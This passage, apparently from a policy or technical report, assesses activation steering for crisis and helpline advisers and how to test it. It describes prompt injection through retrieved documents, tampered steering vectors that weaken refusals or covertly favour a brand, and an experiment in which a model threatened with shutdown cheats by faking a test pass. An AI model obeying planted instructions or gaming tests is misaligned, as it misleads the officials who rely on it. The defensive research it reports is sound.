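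In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) used steering to protect models from instructions planted in retrieved documents. He built a vector from pairs of cases that differed in whether the model followed a planted instruction, and subtracted it from the activations of every token in the retrieved text. This makes the model less likely to treat that text as instructions. The software doesn't have to detect an attack, because it steers all retrieved text.

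He tested this on five open-weight models of eight to 106 billion parameters, using everyday tasks such as banking and travel. Without steering, attacks succeeded in 10% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. With steering, they succeeded in 0.6% to 7.9%, and the models completed at least 93% as many ordinary tasks as before. In a comparison on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded in 9% of cases with steering and in 27% to 42% with three defences based on wording. These results suggest that steering protects against planted instructions better than prompting does.

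The defence also worked against attackers who adapted to it, though less well. On the two models that Russinovich examined most closely, steering cut the success rate of an automated attacker that kept revising its text from 67% to about 18% and from 73% to about 19%. In a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, an attacker who had the exact steering vector and strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

Steering was much less effective when the planted text changed a detail, such as an amount, in a task the user wanted done. Repeated attacks succeeded on 13 of 18 samples with steering, all 18 without it, and 1 of 18 against a fine-tuned model. The steered model appeared to select the changed detail while writing its answer, so steering it while it read the document came too early.

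False facts were also a problem. In the banking tasks, the automated attacker still succeeded nearly half the time, using a false entry in a bill, which contains no instruction for the defence to suppress. A false report of troop movements would also contain no instruction. Another gap appears when an official asks the adviser to carry out the orders in a document, because the model then has a legitimate reason to obey them. The defence does not protect against text that an official pastes into a request. It is also unclear whether the defence would work as well on a model already steered by a restraint vector.

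### Tampering with the vector

An agency that downloads a vector, or the examples to build one, trusts whoever made it. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) altered the example texts used to build vectors for harmless traits, such as answering in Spanish. In most cases the vectors still produced the trait reliably, and a user who recomputed them from the supplied texts would have got the same vectors. But the steered models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. Another language model, asked to screen the altered texts, flagged fewer than 2% of them.

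Removing the known refusal direction undid about 82% of this damage on average, far more than it did for Li and colleagues, presumably because the tampering worked mainly through that direction. The experiment tested only two models, the larger with eight billion parameters.

Tampering can also change a model's recommendations without weakening its refusals. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a steering component that promoted a chosen brand in shopping advice, with a success rate of up to 97.8%, while keeping a high refusal rate on harmful requests. A crisis adviser with a similar component could pass refusal tests and still favour one military option whenever it was asked a certain kind of question.

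Yan and colleagues also audited eight open-source steering libraries. They found no digital signatures or other checks for altered files, no limits on which activations a component may change, and no monitoring while the model runs. One of the eight is rotalabs-steer, apparently from the vendor that proposed that units carry steering vectors into the field as small files.

An agency should treat the steering vector as a security-critical file. It should write its own examples for computing the vector, require two people to approve any change, sign the approved file, and have the software verify the signature each time it loads the file. The software should be able to alter activations only at the approved layer, and should raise an alarm if they change by more than they did in testing. A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since its approval, so the agency has to base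 that approval on tests with hostile inputs.

### A test by attackers who know the defence

Independent testers should carry out the attacks, because the people who built a defence are poor judges of it. The testers should know the model, the vector, the operating point and any correction to the vector, since an adversary may eventually learn these too. They should also have equal time to develop separate attacks on the steered and unsteered models, because text refined against one may not work on the other, and reusing it would make the comparison unfair.

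The testers would use realistic crisis files containing message logs, intelligence summaries and reports from allies. Each file would come in a clean version and in versions with a false report, a planted instruction, or both. The rest of the file should contain enough evidence to expose the false report, because otherwise an adviser that believed it wouldn't be making an avoidable mistake.

Here is an invented result, showing how often each model recommends a forceful option that experts consider clearly wrong.

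| | Clean file | File with a false report | Effect of the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12% | 30% | +18 points |
| Steered | 4% | 28% | +24 points |

The steered model has lower error than the unsteered model both on clean files and on files containing a false report, but the false report changes its advice more. Steering reduces error by eight points on clean files and by only two on files with the false report. Testing on clean files alone would have made steering look four times as useful as it is against an active adversary.

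Testers should also try jailbreaks, and include harmless requests to check whether steering makes the model refuse more often. For a helpline, they would disguise requests for dangerous information and have clinicians judge the replies. Repeating the same tests with a written instruction instead of the steering vector would show whether steering or prompting resists jailbreaks better.

The agency should write its rule for stopping before it starts using the adviser. For each type of attack, the rule might require the entire 95% confidence interval for the increase in success rate over the unsteered model to lie below five percentage points. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time without steering and 31% with it. With 400 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error is about ± 6.4 points, so the true increase could be more than seven points and the vector fails. With 2,000 runs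 in each condition, the margin is about ± 2.9 points and the vector passes.

Once the adviser is in use, the agency should stop relying on it if the vector's signature doesn't match, if someone finds an attack that the testers missed, or if anyone has changed the model or the vector without repeating the tests. Officials should not use its advice again until the testers have cleared the system. Setting the steering strength to zero would not be enough, because it would bring back the unsteered model, which the agency had already judged too ready to escalate and which would still be reading any planted reports. An adversary might trigger this rule on purpose to take the adviser away at the worst moment, so officials also need to practise working without it.

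## What else steering changes in the advice

Steering can weaken a model's safeguards against attack, and it can also make the model's advice worse when nobody is attacking. A model steered towards restraint still has to report facts correctly, reason soundly and give a warning when one is due. None of the experiments on these side effects involved a crisis, and most used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they are more useful for deciding what an agency should check than for estimating how much damage it should expect.

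### Invented facts

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Using the standard difference of averages, they made the summaries more positive or negative, easier or harder to read, or more focused on a topic. They could make the summaries toxic only at high steering strengths.

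As the steering strength rose, the models first added invented facts to their summaries that fitted the steering, such as good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated the same few words until the text was useless. The invented facts are harder to notice than the repetition because the summary still reads well.

In one example, after flight MH17 was lost over Ukraine, the airline Finnair had to retract a claim that it didn't fly there. A one-billion-parameter model steered towards positive sentiment wrote that people had praised Finnair and that the airline didn't fly over Ukraine, "which was a great relief for passengers".

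Braun and colleagues had people count contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. Llama-3.1-8B produced one without steering, and three or four when steered towards negative or positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5. With the one-billion-parameter model, the count rose from four to nine or ten. Steering for readability did less harm. These samples are small, but the automated quality scores for the larger model stayed flat at the same strengths, so a test that relied on them would have missed the problem.

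Invented facts matter most in a situation report, because officials use it to work out what is happening before they consider any options. They can disagree with a recommendation, but a false statement that the other side has withdrawn its launchers looks like a fact. The invented facts also tend to support whatever the steering favours, so officials might not catch the error by comparing reports from several offices that used the same restraint vector. This is another reason to apply the vector only to recommendations, although a steered model could still misstate the report when justifying its advice.

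Prompting alone hardly affected the quality of the summaries. It gave less control than steering in small models and about as much in large ones. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best trade-off between control and quality. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed the sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. An agency that finds its vector too weak should therefore try adding a written instruction before raising the strength.

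### Changes in other behaviours

Steering one behaviour can change others, which Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, call entanglement. Their benchmark, first released in 2025 as *SteeringControl*, applies five steering methods to three models of two to eight billion parameters. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias, and then measured everything else the benchmark covers:

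entanglement = √[average of (steered score − unsteered score)²]

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If three other scores change by +2, −2 and −10 points, their average change is −3.3 points, but the entanglement is 6 points.

Social behaviours, such as uncritical agreement with the user, were the most vulnerable and worsened by as much as 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26%, though one model barely changed. Steering against invented facts shifted the models' political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The tests didn't include steering for restraint, so an agency would have to measure the side effects of its own vector. It should check agreement with the user in particular, since a more agreeable adviser would be less likely to contradict an official who had misread the situation.

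Siu and colleagues normally excluded settings that changed a model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without that filter, steering often worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering reduced the side effects without removing them. It did badly on bias because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones and the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

Reasoning held up well in this benchmark, with entanglement below 2%. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports less reassuring results for steering inside the attention heads. A head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into shares of attention, which determine how much weight each token gets. Suppose that in a report "unconfirmed" scores 2 and "the" scores 0, so "unconfirmed" gets 88% of the attention the two words share. If steering changes both scores to 1,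 each word gets half, and the model may treat a rumour as a fact.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, steering often moved attention away from the few tokens that mattered, more so at higher strengths. Removing only the part of the vector responsible for this made the loss of ability five to seven times smaller and kept over 95% of the steering effect. Their results may differ from the benchmark's because of the benchmark's filter, or because they steer at a different place.

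In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering models to judge arguments by their form rather than their content also sharply reduced their performance on factual questions. Their performance on formal logic often held up better.

### Confidence

An official needs to know how confident the model is in its advice. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering raises or lowers a model's stated confidence roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The model in that test stated its confidence without solving the problem, so its stated confidence changed without any new evidence about the answer.

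Steering can also change how often a model answers more than it changes how accurate its answers are. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, which was allowed to decline questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Out of every 100 questions, right answers therefore rose from about 20 to 50, and wrong answers from about 14 to 43.

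Steering towards caution has limits too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three models 4,000 factual questions, several times each. They separated confident errors, where a model kept giving the same wrong answer, from uncertain ones, where its answers varied. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones, and it rarely produced a correct answer. If a model advising in a crisis were confidently wrong about an attack, steering it towards caution might do very little.

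Steering sometimes improves calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that steering against overconfidence improved calibration up to a moderate strength, after which the gains usually levelled off or reversed. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) improved both accuracy and calibration in three models by steering towards correct answers. But those vectors were designed to improve accuracy or calibration, unlike a restraint vector.

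### Predicting a behaviour and changing it

A direction in a model's activations can predict a behaviour without causing it. If an agency finds a direction that predicts alarmist advice and subtracts it, the advice may therefore stay alarmist. Suppose one number in the activations rises whenever the model is about to recommend escalation, but later layers use that number only to choose verb tenses. A probe could predict escalation perfectly from the number, but setting it to zero would change the verb tenses and leave the recommendation the same.

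Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe told the two groups apart perfectly. But when the researchers steered with the average difference in activations between the groups, the model refused fewer of the questions about invented things and made up more answers. For output format, though, a single direction both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks.

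*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar failure with types of behaviour in step-by-step reasoning. Across 11,556 generated answers, probes could predict the type, but steering along a single direction didn't switch it. Steering along eight directions at once, at high strength, switched 14 of 57 examples of one type.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from one built to separate two kinds of text to the standard vector, which is the plain difference of averages. They adjusted the strengths so that every direction disturbed neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the standard vector than those that predicted best. The standard vector is therefore a more sensible starting point for steering than a good probe.

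*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an experiment by one researcher posted on the forum LessWrong, tested both approaches on a decision. Gemma-2-2B played a coding assistant on its last attempt at an impossible test, under threat of shutdown, and could cheat by faking a pass. It cheated 26% of the time without steering, 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4% when steered the opposite way. In a second scenario with a different way to cheat, steering in either direction reduced cheating. Steering with a direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions also changed the cheating rate in most scenarios, and in one lowered it from 65% to 20%. Subtracting directions that predicted cheating did not consistently reduce it.

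This evidence is weak because the samples were small, the two models that graded the answers agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and the forum's automated screening rejected the post under its ban on machine-written text. Still, it is a reason not to assume a calmer model will behave better.

A probe could still serve as an alarm, but only if it works in unfamiliar crises. In the forum experiment, probes applied to the model's activations before it answered predicted cheating well under conditions included in their training, but no better than chance under conditions left out of it.

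### Resistance to steering

A large model may sometimes recover from steering while it is still writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on. It restarted successfully in 3.8% of its answers, compared with under 1% for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

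The restarts seem to happen mainly because the model reads its own text. When the researchers had an unsteered copy continue the off-topic openings, it restarted more often than the steered model and recovered in about 95% of those cases, compared with about half for the steered model. Recent on-topic text explained only about half of how well the steered model then stayed on topic, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

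A crisis adviser's resistance to steering could help if someone had tampered with the vector, because the adviser might return to the question and the reader might see that something was wrong. But resistance could also undermine a sound restraint vector. A memo might open with restraint and then reverse itself, and an official would have to guess which half to trust. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised successful restarts to 14.8%, so an operator who tells an adviser to check its own work might weaken the steering by accident.

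A restraint vector may trigger fewer restarts than an off-topic one, because restraint is relevant to a question about a crisis. McKenzie and colleagues say that resistance to safety-related steering remains untested. They also can't tell whether the 70-billion-parameter model resisted more because of its size, its design or its training. They cite earlier work that found contrastive activation addition less effective in larger models, but Braun and colleagues found larger models easier to steer when summarising.

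### Over-correction

A restraint vector that reduces needless escalation may also make the adviser fail to respond to more real attacks. Suppose that, without steering, an adviser recommends escalation on 20% of false warnings of attack and misses 2% of real attacks. With steering, it escalates on only 5% of false warnings but misses 6% of real attacks.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of warnings that are real, and on the costs of a needless escalation (*F*) and a missed attack (*M*). For each warning, steering saves an average of (1 − *b*) × 0.15 × *F* and adds *b* × 0.04 × *M*. It is a net loss when

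*M* / *F* > 3.75 × (1 − *b*) / *b*

| Share of warnings that are real | Needless escalations avoided per 1,000 warnings | Extra attacks missed per 1,000 warnings | Net loss if a miss is worse than a needless escalation by a factor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 20 | 3.75 |
| 10% | 135 | 4 | 34 |
| 1% | 149 | 0.4 | 371 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 0.04 | 3,746 |

When nearly all warnings are false, steering is worthwhile unless missing a real attack is hundreds or thousands of times worse than escalating needlessly. But the share of warnings that are real can change quickly. Suppose a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a needless escalation. If 1% of warnings are real, steering halves the average harm per warning, from the equivalent of 0.22 needless escalations to 0.11. If 10% are real, it raises the average from 0.38 to 0.65. An agency that fixed its operating point in peacetime could find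 that steering increased the harm just as war became likely.

If one in 20 needless escalations provoked a war as bad as a missed attack, a missed attack would be at most 20 times as harmful as a needless escalation. Steering would then be worthwhile as long as fewer than about 16% of warnings were real.

### Measuring gains and losses together

To detect over-correction, researchers should give the steered and unsteered models the same cases and make four measurements.

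| Measurement | Cases | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Experts agree that force would be wrong | Whether the model recommends force, however calm its tone |
| Factual accuracy | Files with a checked list of facts | Facts that the answer contradicts, leaves out or invents |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers | The stated probability and the true answer |
| Missed warnings | Experts agree that a warning is due | Whether the answer gives a clear warning |

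People should check the facts against the file, because automated scoring did not catch the invented facts in the summaries. On a helpline, a missed warning would be a reply that soothes a suicidal person without addressing the danger.

Researchers should also compare the models case by case. Suppose the unsteered model misses 10 of 500 real attacks and the steered one misses 30, with five misses in common. Steering then fixed five misses and caused 25 new ones. The agency could examine those 25 for a common cause.

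A steering vector can seem to improve a model's calibration just by lowering every probability the model gives. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a real attack and 0 for a false warning. Lower scores are better. Suppose the unsteered model always gives a 60% chance of attack and the steered one always gives 30%. Neither model's probabilities distinguish real attacks from false warnings. If 10% of the warnings are real, steering improves the score from 0.34 to 0.13, but if half are real, it worsens the score from 0.26 to 0.29. Researchers should therefore report the results for real attacks and false warnings separately.

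Steering should also be compared with a stricter decision threshold on the unsteered model. If the threshold reduces needless escalation to 5% while missing no more than 6% of attacks, steering has no advantage to justify its side effects. A moderate vector combined with a written instruction should be tested the same way, since that combination gave the best trade-off in the summaries.

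## How rarely the system may fail, and how many tests would show it

An agency needs a limit on how often a steered adviser may fail, and enough tests to show that the adviser stays within it. Comparing the steered adviser with an unsteered one shows whether steering helped, but the steered adviser may still fail too often to use.

### From a consequence to a rate

This section's example is an adviser that reads reports of a possible attack and recommends a response to a defence ministry's duty officer. It runs on an open-weight model steered with a restraint vector. A failure is a recommendation that experts have marked in advance as clearly wrong, such as using force in response to a false warning or doing nothing about a real attack. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure, nor does a choice on which the experts disagree.

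How often such failures are tolerable depends on what happens after them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a computer's reliability requirement should come from an analysis of the larger system it belongs to. Here the larger system includes the officials who read the advice:

disasters per year = requests per year × *p* × *a* × *h*

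where *p* is the adviser's failure rate per request, *a* is the chance that officials act on a failed recommendation, and *h* is the chance that acting on it causes irreversible harm. Suppose the ministry makes 200 requests a year, *a* is one in five and *h* is one in ten. If the government will accept one disaster in 1,000 years, then

200 × *p* × 0.2 × 0.1 ≤ 0.001

so *p* can be at most 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

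All of these numbers are invented, and the last is a political choice. The limit also depends heavily on how officials use the adviser. In a two-week crisis they might make 50 requests a day and, with no time to check, act on half of the failed recommendations. An adviser that failed once in 4,000 requests would then have an almost 0.9% chance of causing a disaster in those two weeks, nearly nine times the risk the government had accepted for a whole year. To stay within the yearly limit, the adviser could fail at most once in 35,000 requests.

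Steering would have to be very effective to reach either figure. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its escalation answers. If all of those were failures and steering removed nine-tenths of them, about 1 in 530 escalation answers would still be a failure, nearly eight times the peacetime limit.

Other fields have set limits in a similar way. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They also note that a surgical robot might need to be only moderately dependable, because the human activity it replaces is prone to failure. A helpline could likewise base its limit on how often its counsellors miss a danger.

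### The bands of a safety standard

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that electronic systems carry out, such as shutting down a reactor. It has four safety integrity levels, defined by how often a function may fail when it is needed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how many times in a row software must work to support a claim that it meets each level.

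| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Each number of demands is for the least strict end of its level. The peacetime limit of 1 in 4,000 falls in level 3, and the crisis limit of 1 in 35,000 falls in level 4, the strictest.

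The standard is only an analogy here, because it covers functions with a known right response, such as opening a relief valve when the temperature rises. These bands are also meant for functions that are seldom needed, while those in constant use have limits on failures per hour. Still, the comparison suggests that a ministry relying on this adviser would be asking a language model to be as reliable as engineers require emergency shutdown systems to be.

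### Counting tests without a failure

The numbers in the table come from a short calculation. If the adviser fails on a share *p* of requests, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, an adviser exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

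*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The number of tests needed, all without a failure, is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The peacetime limit of 1 in 4,000 therefore needs 12,000 tests, and the crisis limit needs 105,000.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone with no prior opinion about a program has watched it run for some time without failing, they should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. After 3,000 clean tests, the adviser therefore has only about a 50% chance of getting through its next 3,000 requests without a failure.

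Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good advisers. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and an adviser's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. An agency could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 tests. It would have to decide this before starting, because extending the test only after seeing a failure would give the adviser two chances to pass.

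For the most critical software, the testing time becomes impossibly long. In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

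A crisis adviser is easier to test, because its failure limit is far less strict and testers can send it requests much faster than crises produce them. Butler and Finelli recognise this exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers need only a tenth of a second for each, they could test even the one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days. But Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of 12,000 answers would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Experts could avoid most of this work by marking the clearly wrong options in advance, but testers would then have to give the adviser multiple-choice questions instead of asking it for memos.

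Engineers disagree about how much statistical testing is worth doing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends it, most strongly at level 4, but that the standard also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more positive in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement seems worth trying for a crisis adviser with a failure limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

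### What counts as one test

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, the chance of failure stays constant, testers detect every failure, and inputs in use follow exactly the same distribution as those in the tests. The program's output must also depend only on its current input.

A language model seems to break the last condition, since it picks words at random and its answers depend on earlier messages. Testers can treat the random draws as part of the input. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with memory in programs that restart at intervals by counting everything between one restart and the next as a single input. Under this approach, a two-day conversation containing 50 questions would be one test, not 50. The agency would have to set its limit per conversation and make sure that nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

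Failures are harder to detect in advice than in a relief valve. If graders notice only 60% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. An agency could estimate the share of failures that graders notice by mixing known failures into the answers they read.

Hidden dependencies can also make good test results misleading. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on satellite-navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A crisis adviser might have a similar hidden dependency on a translation service or a database, so testers should cut these off one at a time.

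### Why repeated runs are not independent tests

The easiest way to get thousands of tests is to run the same scenarios many times. The benchmark has 76 escalation scenarios, so 100 runs of each would give 7,600 answers. If none failed and every run counted as independent, the result would support an upper limit of about 1 in 2,500 on the failure rate.

But runs of the same scenario share the same facts. If the file contains a misleading satellite report that the model tends to treat as accurate, the model will probably fail in many runs. If the scenario is easy, the hundredth success adds almost no information beyond the first ten. Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis, and calculate their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios.

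A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much repeated runs are worth:

effective tests = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they always turn out the same. With a correlation of 0.3, the 7,600 runs count as

7,600 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 248

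tests, which supports a limit of only about 1.2%, or 1 in 83. The table shows how little the extra runs help.

| Runs of each of the 76 scenarios | Effective tests | Limit supported if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 205 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 248 | 1.2% |
| Unlimited | 253 | 1.2% |

These figures are approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average and is less reliable when failures are very rare. The value of 0.3 is also an assumption, and a test without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster. If the model either always or never fails on a given scenario, the correlation is 1 and the 7,600 runs count as only 76 tests. Steering could raise the correlation, because an anti-steerable case may go wrong nearly every time. A cautious agency would therefore count all runs of the same scenario as one test.

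Scenarios may not be independent of each other either. Two people wrote all 76 in the benchmark, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the writers' institutional and national viewpoint may have shaped what the scenarios cover. Anything both writers overlooked would be missing from the whole set. Recruiting writers from several countries and professions would help, but they might still share a blind spot.

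With a correlation of 0.3 and 100 runs per scenario, showing that the system fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes about 920 scenarios. Showing that it fails at most once in 4,000 takes about 3,700, which is 48 times as many as the benchmark has. If each scenario took an expert one day to write and review, 3,700 would take one person about 16 years, or 16 people one year. A large defence ministry could fund that. A hospital has an advantage because it can use past patients, whose cases are closer to independent of each other.

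### When use differs from the tests

Even a test of 3,700 scenarios would show only how the adviser performs on similar requests. The invented example below compares the requests in a test with those the adviser receives in use.

| Type of request | Share in the tests | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Border clash | 60% | 50% |
| Collision at sea | 30% | 25% |
| False warning of attack | 10% | 15% |
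| A type nobody foresaw | 0% | 10% |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Here the differences are 10, 5, 5 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is 15%. It also equals the largest gap between the shares that any group of requests has in the two columns. Here that group is false warnings and unforeseen types, which together make up 25% of requests in use but only 10% of the tests.

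The requests on which the adviser fails are one such group, so their share can't differ between tests and use by more than this distance:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + total variation distance

An adviser with a tested failure rate of 0.1% could therefore fail on up to 15.1% of requests in use. It would reach that rate only if it failed on nearly every request of the kinds that became more common. More plausibly, it might fail on half of the unforeseen requests and perform as tested on the rest, which would give a failure rate of about 5%.

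Novelty therefore matters far more than a few thousand extra tests. If only 1% of requests were of an unforeseen type and the adviser failed on half of them, its failure rate would be at least 0.5%, or 20 times the peacetime limit of 1 in 4,000. To guarantee that limit through this formula, the agency would have to know that tests and use differed by less than 0.025%. Nobody could establish that for crises, because there are too few of them to measure what they are like. The true distance between tests and use would also exceed 15% in this example if requests of the same type differed between the two in wording or in the countries involved, or if an adversary chose what the adviser reads.

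Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. A particular combination of inputs can switch some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Operating records usually leave that mode out, so they may show millions of hours without a failure. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers have no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

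The agency can report the failure rate separately for each type of request and recalculate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes. This works if false warnings become more common, but not if a type of request appears that was never in the tests.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers some civilian crisis advisers. According to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. A chatbot that talks to suicidal people doesn't clearly fit that wording, though other parts of the Act might cover it.

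Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of tests, so a company that sells a triage adviser has to decide what is appropriate and justify it.

These rules don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's timeline. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which would include many ambulance services and public hospitals.

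Once the rules apply, testing before sale won't be enough, because companies must also monitor high-risk systems after selling them and have a written plan for doing so (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the ministry's adviser. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons but doesn't cover advisers. A defence ministry would therefore have to set its own failure limit.

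### Relying on the adviser less

An agency that can't show a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 could instead make failures less dangerous. For example, it could have a second team work from the original reports without seeing the advice, and let officials act only if that team reaches the same conclusion. If this reduces the share of failed recommendations that officials act on from one in five to one in 50, the tolerable failure rate rises to 1 in 400, and the number of test scenarios needed to show it falls from 3,700 to about 370.

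The check takes time, however, so the agency would have to stop using the adviser when a decision was due within minutes. It would also have to keep to 200 requests a year, or lower the limit again. These restrictions remove much of the appeal of a fast adviser in a crisis. But writing 370 scenarios is realistic, and the second team would also offer some protection against unforeseen situations, which no number of scenarios can fully cover.

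### A staged programme

With those restrictions in place, an agency could test the adviser in stages, and stop at any stage it failed.

Testers would first freeze the operating point, the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the documents the adviser can search. They would then write down the pass marks before anyone saw a result, including separate marks for unfamiliar crises, reworded requests, hostile inputs and side effects.

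| Stage | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 370 unseen scenarios, 100 runs each | No failures |
| Silent trial | 200 real requests over a year | No failures, and at most two requests of a type missing from the simulation |
| Limited use | Up to 200 requests a year, each with an independent check | Suspend use after one failure, end it after two in a year |

The scenarios in the simulation must be new to everyone who built or tuned the vector. The agency should also choose its vector using other scenarios and run the final test on that vector alone. If it tested ten vectors that were each exactly at the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass by luck, compared with 5% for a single vector.

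In the silent trial, the adviser receives real requests at the same time as the staff, but decision-makers don't see its answers. A panel later judges the adviser's recommendations and the staff's decisions without knowing which is which. For a military adviser, this trial can't confirm the failure rate. Two hundred requests without a failure support an upper limit of only 1.5% on that rate, and lowering the limit to 1 in 400 would take six years. The trial is more useful for finding out what real requests look like. If 20 of the 200 were of types missing from the simulation, the simulation results would be weak evidence about a tenth of the adviser's work. A year might also pass without a crisis, so the agency should run the adviser silently during military exercises too.

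A hospital could learn much more from a silent trial. Suppose its emergency department sees 200 patients a day, one in ten of whom has a true emergency, and the hospital wants the adviser to miss fewer than 1 in 400 emergencies. It would need to see about 1,200 emergencies without a miss, which would take 60 days. Staff would still have to follow up the patients sent home, because otherwise they might never learn of a missed emergency.

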